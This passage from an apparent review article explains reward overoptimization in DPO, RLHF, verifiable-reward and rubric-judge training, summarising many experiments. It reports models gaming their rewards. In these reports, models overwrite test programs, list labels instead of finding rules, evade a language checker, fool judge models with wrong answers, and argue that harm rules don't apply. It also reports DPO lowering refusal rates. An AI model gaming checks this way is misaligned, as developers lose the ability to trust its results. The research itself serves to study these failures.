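The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking their rules, for example by answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The three models ended up about equally harmful, and all of them produced arguments that the rule against harm didn't apply. In response to a question about using stolen credit cards, the model whose rules came without a justification wrote that the request was "about crime, but not violence", while the model whose rules came with one wrote that the user was "just asking for an analysis".

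This was a narrow test, with a small model and only one training run per constitution. America's interests are also an odd reason not to help a thief, and better reasons might have held up better. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that constitutional training may have lasted in earlier studies because the later rewards didn't oppose it. Overoptimization is a less favourable case because the unwanted habit earns higher rewards. If a judge keeps giving higher scores to replies that call the user valued, explaining in the constitution why empty reassurance is unkind will help only if the judge applies that explanation when scoring.

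## Does DPO avoid it by having no separate reward model?

DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit and its policy generates no responses during training. The policy still learns a reward from a limited set of comparisons, and the quality of its responses rises and then falls, much as in RLHF.

### How DPO turns comparisons into a loss

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO in 2023 from the policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. If π(y) is the probability that this policy gives to response y, π_ref(y) is the reference policy's probability and r(y) is the reward, then

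π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Calculating it would mean adding up over every possible response, which isn't feasible. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

The term β × log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. If raters preferred response w to response l, the loss for that comparison is

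loss = log(1 + exp(−β × (log ratio of w − log ratio of l)))

where the log ratio of a response is log(π/π_ref). This is the penalty that RLHF uses to train a reward model, with β times the log ratio as the score. That score is the implicit reward.

Suppose β is 0.1. One summary of the beach post has become 20 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and another has become half as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.30 and −0.07, so the policy predicts that raters will choose the first summary 59% of the time. If they did choose it, training raises its probability relative to the other's, and the size of the update is proportional to the 41% probability that the policy gave to the other summary. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly and confidently therefore have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

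DPO did well in early tests. On movie reviews, with a classifier as the true reward, it earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. But in a dialogue test, DPO's win rate dropped slightly late in training. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether this was overoptimization and how overoptimization would appear in DPO.

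### The same rise and fall

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, took up that question. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). All three use the implicit reward but turn it into different losses. If x is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the losses are:

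| Method | Loss | Effect once x passes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−x)) | Keeps widening the gap, more and more weakly |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − x) | Stops |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | Pulls the gap back to 1 |

The researchers trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β and 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. Each trained model then summarized 256 new posts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared its summaries with those in the dataset.

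With all three methods, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a low β, which allows more drift, typically did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data, or about 23,000 comparisons. After that, their summaries got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. IPO drifted less at the same β and overoptimized less, as expected from its loss. A smaller check using Gemma2-2b and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data instead showed similar trends for DPO and SLiC.

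Larger models also did better. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further and began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger reward model reduces overoptimization but that a larger policy makes little difference. The two results are compatible because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

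The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the typical error of a parabola in the KL divergence. But a parabola in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fits about as well, and that is the shape of the curve for best-of-n. The experiment shows that quality rises and then falls, but not which formula is right.

The problem persists with newer models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained several models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons between responses from many language models. For every base model, the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. The peak came much later than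 in the 2024 experiments, so there is no standard number of epochs to stop after.

The usual training statistics don't show when to stop either. In the 2024 experiments, the share of comparisons that a model ranked correctly had little or no relationship with its win rate under DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better at both. The loss was no better a guide, and Barla and colleagues found that stopping at the lowest loss on evaluation data picked a worse version than the best one available. These statistics measure how well the policy ranks two given responses, and a policy that ranks well may still write bad responses.

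### Why the loss permits it

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log ratios are +5 for the preferred response and −5 for the rejected one. The preferred response has become about 150 times more likely and the rejected one about 150 times less likely, as intended. The difference is 10, so the loss is log(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.31.

If the log ratios are instead −2 and −12, the difference is still 10 and the loss is still 0.31, but the preferred response has become about 7 times less likely and the rejected one about 160,000 times less likely. The probability they lost has gone to other responses, which may not appear in any comparison.

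Rafailov and colleagues give an extreme example with one prompt and three possible responses. One rater prefers the first response to the second, another has the opposite preference, and nobody has compared either with the third. A policy that writes the first two equally often minimizes the loss, but so does one that always writes the third.

Real data leave similar gaps, because a dataset covers only a tiny fraction of possible responses. The researchers tested this on a small artificial problem where they could track every possible sequence of three choices. They gave a simple network a few examples to imitate and then trained it on a single comparison. All three methods could move much of the probability to sequences that were in neither the examples nor the comparison. Repeated DPO runs distributed that probability differently, as expected if the loss doesn't determine where it goes.

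This may seem odd, since the objective behind DPO includes a KL penalty. But the derivation describes the policy that is optimal for a given reward, and the comparisons don't settle the reward of responses they leave out. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain how the penalty loses its effect. If D is the difference between the two log ratios, then near the start of training the DPO loss is approximately

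log 2 − βD/2 + β²D²/8

The middle term rewards a larger difference, and the last term restrains it. The last term pushes the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty only if the compared responses come from the current policy. DPO's comparisons are fixed, so as the policy drifts, they become less representative of its responses. In a test with four possible responses, the last term's direction nearly matched the KL penalty's when β was high. When β was low, the two directions diverged quickly and could even become opposed.

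RLHF has a related weakness, since its reward model also has to extrapolate to unfamiliar responses. But the RLHF policy generates responses during training, so the reward model scores them and the KL penalty applies to them. DPO doesn't generate responses during training, so unfamiliar responses can gain probability without either check.

Barla and colleagues measure how much data this requires. For each response, they divide the square of the policy's probability of writing it by its probability of appearing in the comparisons, then add up the results. The total is 10 for a policy that always writes a response making up a tenth of the data, and a million for one that always writes a response making up a millionth. For a cautious method, which discounts rewards based on little evidence, the number of comparisons needed depends on the total for the good policy it is meant to match. The guarantee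 for DPO depends on the largest total for any policy, including policies that write terrible responses, because DPO treats a poorly supported guess as if it were accurate.

### Where the lost probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses. The researchers reproduced it in about the simplest setting possible, training a model with DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected word. The prompt gave a statement and asked the model to say in one word whether it agreed. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

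| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

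Replacing "No" with "Yes" reverses the answer, unlike a harmless change from "Yes" to "yes". The reversal happened when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings.

Razin and colleagues trace it to how models represent words. A model stores each word as a list of numbers, and training it to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes it along the difference between their lists. In an invented example, the first number measures how positive a word is and the second how casual. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1), a push toward positive, casual words. Multiplying each word's numbers by these and adding the results gives the change in its score: 2 for "Yes", 0 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "Yes" gains the most, so the probability of "No" can fall as that of "Yes" rises, even though "Yes" wasn't in the comparison.

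The same effect can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to prefer refusals to unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the comparisons whose two responses the model represented most similarly prevented the drop. The comparisons favoured refusal but the policy learned to comply more often, so the drop was a modelling error.

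Mathematics is also vulnerable, because most possible answers to a problem are wrong and the lost probability can easily go to them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several findings that DPO tends to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning.

However, a fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always a bad sign. Developers often train the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses before they begin DPO. The reference policy then typically writes responses like these, so almost any change to the policy makes them less likely on average. In the 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that the preferred summaries had to become somewhat less likely for win rates to improve, and that win rates declined only when those summaries became less likely still.

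Later work has found the same pattern. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the preferred and rejected responses also both become less likely on average in test data, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that both can fall while the gap between them widens. *ACPO* (2026) found a version of it in models that handle images as well as text. The implicit reward of the preferred response rose briefly and then fell back to about 2, while that of the rejected response dropped to −25. A modified loss kept the preferred response's reward higher but ended with almost the same gap, about 27, so a developer who watched only the gap would have seen little difference between the two losses.

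### Longer answers

Response length is the best-known feature that DPO exaggerates. Rafailov and colleagues summarize earlier work by Park and colleagues, which found that responses kept getting longer throughout DPO training, even after their quality stopped improving.

The arithmetic of DPO's loss may contribute to longer responses. The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its words, so if each word becomes 5% more likely, the log ratio rises by about 2 nats for a 40-word summary and about 20 for a 400-word summary. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's training process is sensitive to length. A corrected version of DPO produced responses 10 to 40% shorter and performed better.

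But correcting for length doesn't remove overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length correction. Its win rate was higher once they adjusted for length, but it still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse. At low KL divergences, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one.

They also measured how well length explained the variation in implicit reward across a model's own summaries. It explained more for small models and for models held close to the reference policy. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little room to change, relies on simple features such as length. Quality fell mostly in the runs that drifted furthest from the reference policy, where length explained less, so the policies must have been exploiting other features too. The loss leaves the reward of unfamiliar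 responses unconstrained in many ways, and a length correction addresses only one of them.

### How far to trust GPT-4's win rates

GPT-4's preferences are also a proxy for quality. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human judges in 2023 and found that it preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. They then wrote a second prompt that also asked which summary was more concise. The table shows how often each kind of summary beat one written by a PPO policy that always chose its most likely next word.

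| Judge | DPO | Imitation only | PPO with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4, asked about concision | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| People | 58% | 43% | 17% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 ranked DPO behind PPO, while people ranked it ahead. Even with the better prompt, GPT-4 gave the imitation model a win rate 11 points lower than people did. On individual DPO comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%), but its overall win rates still differed from theirs.

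The 2024 study relied entirely on a later version of GPT-4 for its win rates. Its policies learned from choices made by people, whereas in the experiment by Gao and colleagues the gold model supplied both the training labels and the final scores. A drop in GPT-4's win rate could therefore mean that the policy had failed to match the raters' preferences, or that it had followed them in a direction that GPT-4 rates lower. Asking people to compare summaries from before and after the peak would help distinguish the two explanations.

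### Writing new responses during training

If fixed comparisons are the problem, the obvious remedy is to collect new ones as the policy changes. Online DPO does this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes one version:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
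4. The policy trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, then writes new responses.

The comparisons now cover the policy's current responses. A bad response that gains probability tends to appear among them, where the reward model can give it a low score. According to Nguyen and colleagues' argument, the squared term in the loss also works as a KL penalty again, because the responses come from the current policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which online DPO finds a better policy than DPO on fixed data.

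But this version needs a separate reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid, and it has to generate text throughout training. It can also exploit the reward model's mistakes, as RLHF does. In 2024 experiments by Tang and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, both online and offline methods overoptimized, but the offline methods deteriorated more. The coverage and quality of the offline data didn't convincingly explain the difference, so the KL penalty explanation remains a hypothesis.

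Online training can also make a policy's responses less varied. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that as the responses become more alike, so do the examples the policy learns from next. If every new response to a hostile prompt includes "You are valued", no comparison between them can favor a response without the phrase.

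## Do verifiable rewards avoid it?

Verifiable rewards avoid some overoptimization. A program that compares a final answer with the known one gives no extra reward for kind phrases or for agreeing with the user. But a policy can still learn to satisfy the program without doing the task, and developers increasingly use a judge for tasks a program can't check.

### What a checker removes and what it leaves

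Checking answers with a program removes the raters and the reward model, but the program can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards.

Checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting right answers. When they accept an answer, it is right at least 99% of the time, but on average they reject 7 to 14% of right answers, often because of how the policy wrote them. For example, a checker that compares text rejects 0.5 when the expected answer is 1/2. These errors withhold reward from good responses but don't reward bad ones.

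Checkers for code often make the opposite error, accepting a wrong program because it passes every test. If the tests for a sorting function use only lists of three numbers, a function that fails on longer lists earns the full reward. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs for models to fix. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from it, an automated search found a fix that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

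A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question about magnets in which the model picked the correct option but explained that one pair of magnets attracted each other, when the picture showed two south poles face to face. A checker that looks only at the chosen option would reward this response.

According to *FAPO* (2025), responses that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning persist throughout training. They can help early on, when the policy can't yet solve problems properly, but later they may reinforce unreliable reasoning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared rewards for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. The model's reasoning scored 0.40 for validity on 45 questions when only the final answer was rewarded, and 0.60 when 90% of the reward was for the steps and 10% for the answer. But rewarding only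 the steps often produced long explanations that contradicted themselves.

Whether flawed reasoning counts as an error depends on what the designers want. Checking the final number is enough if that is all they need, but the reward is misspecified if they want an explanation that a student could learn from.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which models could earn reward either by solving a task or by overwriting the program that tested their solutions. The researchers could measure both the reward and whether the model had solved the task. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and their real performance stopped improving.

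The researchers also trained six models to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of those solutions contained cheating, but two of the six models started cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. At its peak, cheating appeared in 80 to 90% of responses. The cheating also carried over to problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding. After training, 10 to 14% of the LeetCode solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats, depending on the model.

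A policy can also exploit a checker it cannot change. In an experiment by Helff and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, models had to find a general rule that explained how a set of examples was labelled. For example, the rule might be that trains with a red carriage go east. The checker tested only whether the model's rule gave the right labels, so a model could list the label for each train ("train 1 goes east, train 2 goes west") and receive full reward without finding a general rule.

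One trained model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks. From about step 250, the training reward kept rising while performance on the real task stalled. Reward and performance stayed close when the checker also tested the rule on an equivalent version of the problem. The original checker applied its criterion correctly, so this was purely a specification error.

### Random errors and errors a policy can repeat

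How much a checker's errors matter depends on whether the policy can cause them. RLVR often uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. What the policy learns from is therefore the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. If errors are random, the average difference is

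J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose a checker accepts, at random, 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. J is then 0.7, and the policy's expected reward is 0.2 + 0.7 × its accuracy, so the policy can raise its reward only by being right more often. The errors weaken the signal but don't reverse it, as with the independent noise in reward models discussed earlier. Training would favour wrong answers only if J fell below zero.

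Now suppose the checker accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly", and 20% of wrong answers initially contain it. The error rate at the start is the same, but the policy can earn full reward every time by writing "Certainly", whether or not it gets the answer right.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with deliberately faulty checkers. Because they knew the right answers, they could count every false reward.

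| What the faulty checker did | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flipped a moderate share of rewards at random | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejected right answers in a common format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejected right answers written in English | Rose much more slowly |
| Accepted answers that were nearly right | Stalled at a lower level |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalled at a lower level |
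| Accepted any answer containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

The models got past the checker that rejected English. Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that caused the language detector to misclassify them.

The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. A model that opened with "Certainly!" usually went on to do the sum properly, while one that mentioned Python wrote code and then made up the code's output, so training reinforced a bad method. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. Egashira and colleagues found that the result depended mainly on how often the rewarded pattern appeared at the start and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average.

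The error rate before training did not reliably predict how well the models did afterward. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer halved the range of wrong answers that earned reward, but the models did worse than when the researchers accepted them on both sides.

These errors were artificial, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined errors already present in a set of tests for short Python problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the faulty tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems, and the false rewards didn't grow over 800 steps. Each faulty test belonged to a particular problem, so there was probably no single trick the policy could use on many problems.

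Random errors have done more damage in some experiments than the formula predicts. When Lv and colleagues, also cited by Gupta and Joshi, flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72% on a mathematics test with 40% flipped, compared with 76% without errors. Qwen models may be unusually tolerant of reward errors. In another experiment, random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on the same test by 21 points, compared with 29 points from correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

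### When a judge replaces the checker

Problems with known answers also allow a clean test of judges. If a judge grades only correctness, the criterion is exactly what the designers want, so any wrong answer it accepts is a modelling error. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) ran this test on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After being trained on 2,000 worked solutions, they could solve 33% and 61% of the test problems. Each judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but not the right answer. The reward was the judge's confidence that the solution was correct. Wang trained the policies with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty, in 12 combinations of policy and judge.

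The table shows the results for the smaller policy after 150 steps. AUC measures how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones before training. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Final accuracy (33% at start) |
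|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Every judge came to accept far more wrong answers, and no combination clearly improved accuracy. The wrong answers they accepted were usually fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one that the strongest judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

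To test whether the judges' rewards were the problem, Wang repeated the training with the known answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so its failure to improve under the judges came from their rewards. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with correct rewards, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is weak evidence that the judge's rewards were at fault. The drops in accuracy under weaker judges are stronger evidence. Wang points out that this isn't overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' sense, because quality never clearly rose before it fell.

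The experiment tested whether how fast and how far a policy fools its judge depends mostly on the gap in ability between them or on the judge's own ability. If the gap matters most, a judge far ahead of its policy should take longer to fool. How far the judges were fooled depended on the judge. Over the 12 combinations, the correlation between a judge's AUC and how far the policy fooled it was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less.

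Speed was harder to explain. Wang measured how many steps it took for a judge's rejection rate on wrong answers to halve. This took about 26 steps with the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and about 90 with the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge. The gap theory predicts that the first case would take longer, because its gap in ability was larger. A second pair of combinations also contradicted the theory, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations formally.

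The study covers one task and small policies, with two to four runs per combination. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and that judge could solve about as many problems as the policy, so the results provide little evidence about a policy that is more capable than its judge. Wang discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction, and says that he checked the results.

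### Making the judge answer first

A judge may accept a wrong answer even when it could have avoided the mistake itself. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this in self-play, where one model both writes and judges the answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each GSM8K question and judged each one without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

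Accuracy was this low because Zhou made the policy answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning. This was deliberate, because a judge can only overrate a policy that makes mistakes. At 20% accuracy, the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most 80 points, and the measured gap was 74. In a test where the policy could reason and got 84% right, the gap was 9 points.

Other judges also accepted many of the same wrong answers. When Zhou accepted an answer only if judges from three model families all approved it, 55% of the wrong answers still passed. Training directly against the three judges raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three from 41% to 73%.

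When the judge was told to recompute the answer and reject the policy's answer if unsure, its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) was still 0.719. Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" and commit to a result before making any comparison. The rate fell to 0.012 on an audit of 128 questions, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer.

This helps because a judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only a matching answer can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The judge that had been told to recompute had a false-positive rate of 72%, so it couldn't have been solving the problems independently, and the answer it was shown was influencing its verdict.

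Zhou also used an independent judge as the training reward, one that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during the audits. The policy didn't become noticeably more accurate, but it didn't learn to fool the judge either.

This remedy makes the judge close to a checker with a fairly reliable answer key, so it needs a judge that can solve the task and an answer that can be matched exactly. In a test on programming problems without further training, committing to its own solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. The main experiments used school mathematics with reasoning suppressed. When Zhou repeated the self-play with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate rose significantly in only three of five runs.

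### Can a cheap judge be good enough?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using various rubric-based judges. Three stronger models then scored the results. Training with a cheap judge, Gemma 4 26B, produced about 95% of the improvement obtained with the best judge in each comparison, at roughly 1% of the stronger models' grading cost.

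The judge that agreed most with the stronger models wasn't always the best one to train with. The researchers measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of a judge's approvals that are right with the share of good responses it approves. GPT oss 20B had a higher F1 than Grok 4.20, but the policy trained with it scored 0.37 on the medical questions, compared with 0.46 for the policy trained with Grok.

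This can be true even though Wang's and Zhou's judges failed. A policy can repeatedly exploit a single weakness that works on most prompts, whereas many unrelated errors weaken the training signal without giving the policy a consistent way to exploit the judge. Overall agreement counts both kinds of error alike, so a judge with more errors can train a better policy.

The experiment doesn't show which kind of error its judges made. Plesner and colleagues didn't test for exploitable weaknesses, and the stronger models that scored the policies may have shared some of the judges' biases. Longer training might have exposed more weaknesses, though each run already used about ten times as many responses as 150 steps of Wang's. One result suggests exploitation. Qwen3-8B had an F1 of about 0.76 as a judge, the same as Gemma 4 26B, but the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it ended up worse than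 before training, and the researchers didn't establish why. They also didn't repeat runs under controlled conditions, so small differences between judges may be due to chance.

### Auditing a verifier as the policy changes

Developers can look for weaknesses in a verifier before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many unusual responses to find wrong ones it accepts. In the study of faulty Python tests, checking 16 sample solutions per problem was enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false rewards.

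But a policy's responses change during training, so the audit has to continue, and Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show how a continuing audit can mislead. Suppose a response must have the right format and the right answer, and a separate verifier scores the format. The developers test this verifier by checking whether it gives successful responses higher scores than failed ones. If q is the share of failed responses that have the right format, the result is

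AUC = (1 − q) × AUC against format failures + q × AUC against other failures

On GSM8K, q, the share of failed responses that were correctly formatted, was 0.16 before training. The format verifier's AUC was 0.997 against format failures but 0.507, about chance, against the other failures, because it checks only format. Most failures were format failures, so the overall AUC was 0.92. Training then taught the policy the format, which raised q to 0.96 and lowered the overall AUC to 0.51. The verifier still detected format failures almost perfectly, but few remained.

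A developer who saw that fall might retrain the verifier on the policy's latest responses and make the verifier worse. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on programs for analysing heart recordings, which had to run within time and memory limits. The original verifier recognized violations of these limits perfectly. Retraining it to predict overall success lowered its AUC on the limits by about 0.1 for neural networks and by 0.43 to 0.48 for models made of decision trees. When the retrained verifier helped choose among 16 candidate programs, it let through more violations. Even retraining with correct labels for the limits caused a large loss in one setting, because the improved policy produced too few violations to learn from.

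Adding older responses, including violations, to the retraining data prevented the damage. Testing the format or the limits directly, with their own labels, avoids the misleading audit. The retrained verifiers were small models, so the experiment doesn't show how large the damage would be for a language model used as a judge.

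## What happens when rubrics and model judges score open-ended answers?

Developers extend RLVR to open-ended questions by giving a judge a rubric for each prompt. The judge marks every criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the response meets. Training on this reward can improve answers, but a policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Even when the judge is accurate, the policy can learn to meet the criteria in ways that make its answers worse.

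### From a list of criteria to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early paper on the method, a language model writes the rubric. It receives the question and a reference answer, and sorts its criteria into essential points, important ones, optional extras and common pitfalls. Each criterion has a weight w. If g is 1 when the judge marks a criterion as met and 0 when it doesn't, the reward for a rubric with m criteria is

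reward = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Suppose a user has had a sore throat for two days and asks whether to take antibiotics. An invented rubric might be:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that most sore throats are viral and that antibiotics don't work on viruses | 5 |
| Names symptoms that call for a doctor | 3 |
| Suggests two ways to ease the pain | 2 |

A short, correct answer that meets the first two criteria scores 8/10, or 0.8. A long, padded answer meets all three and scores 1.0, even though it also says that gargling salt water kills the virus and that honey is safe for babies of any age. Both claims are false, and the second is dangerous, but no criterion covers either. The judge applied the rubric correctly, so the high score is a specification error.

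The 0.2 difference influences training more than its size suggests, because GRPO usually subtracts the group's average from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If half of the responses score 0.8 and half score 1.0, their normalized rewards are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1.

A rubric can also include penalties. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) gives a version of the formula in which a response earns the weight of a penalty by avoiding it. If the rubric above also had a penalty of 5 for false medical claims, the short answer would score 13/15 (0.87) and the padded one 10/15 (0.67). The penalty works only if someone thinks to add it and the judge recognizes the false claims.

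Another weakness of a weighted sum, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), is that meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. An answer that covers the warning signs and pain relief but never mentions antibiotics scores 0.5, the same as an answer that covers only antibiotics. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* define an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response, but a weighted sum only subtracts the criterion's weight.

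A rubric's stated weights can also differ from its effective weights when the judge gives each criterion a graded score instead of a yes or no. Suppose a judge scores one criterion 0.9 if the response meets it and 0.1 if it doesn't, but scores another 0.6 or 0.4. If the rubric weights them equally, meeting the first criterion adds four times as much to the total score as meeting the second. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the judge correctly separates responses that meet a criterion from those that don't.

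That paper also describes rubric rewards as easier to interpret and less prone to overoptimization than reward models that give one overall score. They are clearly easier to interpret, because developers can see which criteria a policy has started to meet and check whether it really meets them.

### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI made such a check throughout training. They trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics, and had about 26 criteria per prompt in the sample they analysed.

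In each field, one policy trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same responses but had no influence on training. Before training, the weak judge's verdicts matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge's verdicts matched on 92% in both fields.

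Every 25 steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited 25 steps earlier. They defined

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

For example, if a policy gains credit for criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 8 of those points, the exploitation rate is 40%. The table shows how the rate changed on 300 test prompts per field.

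| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

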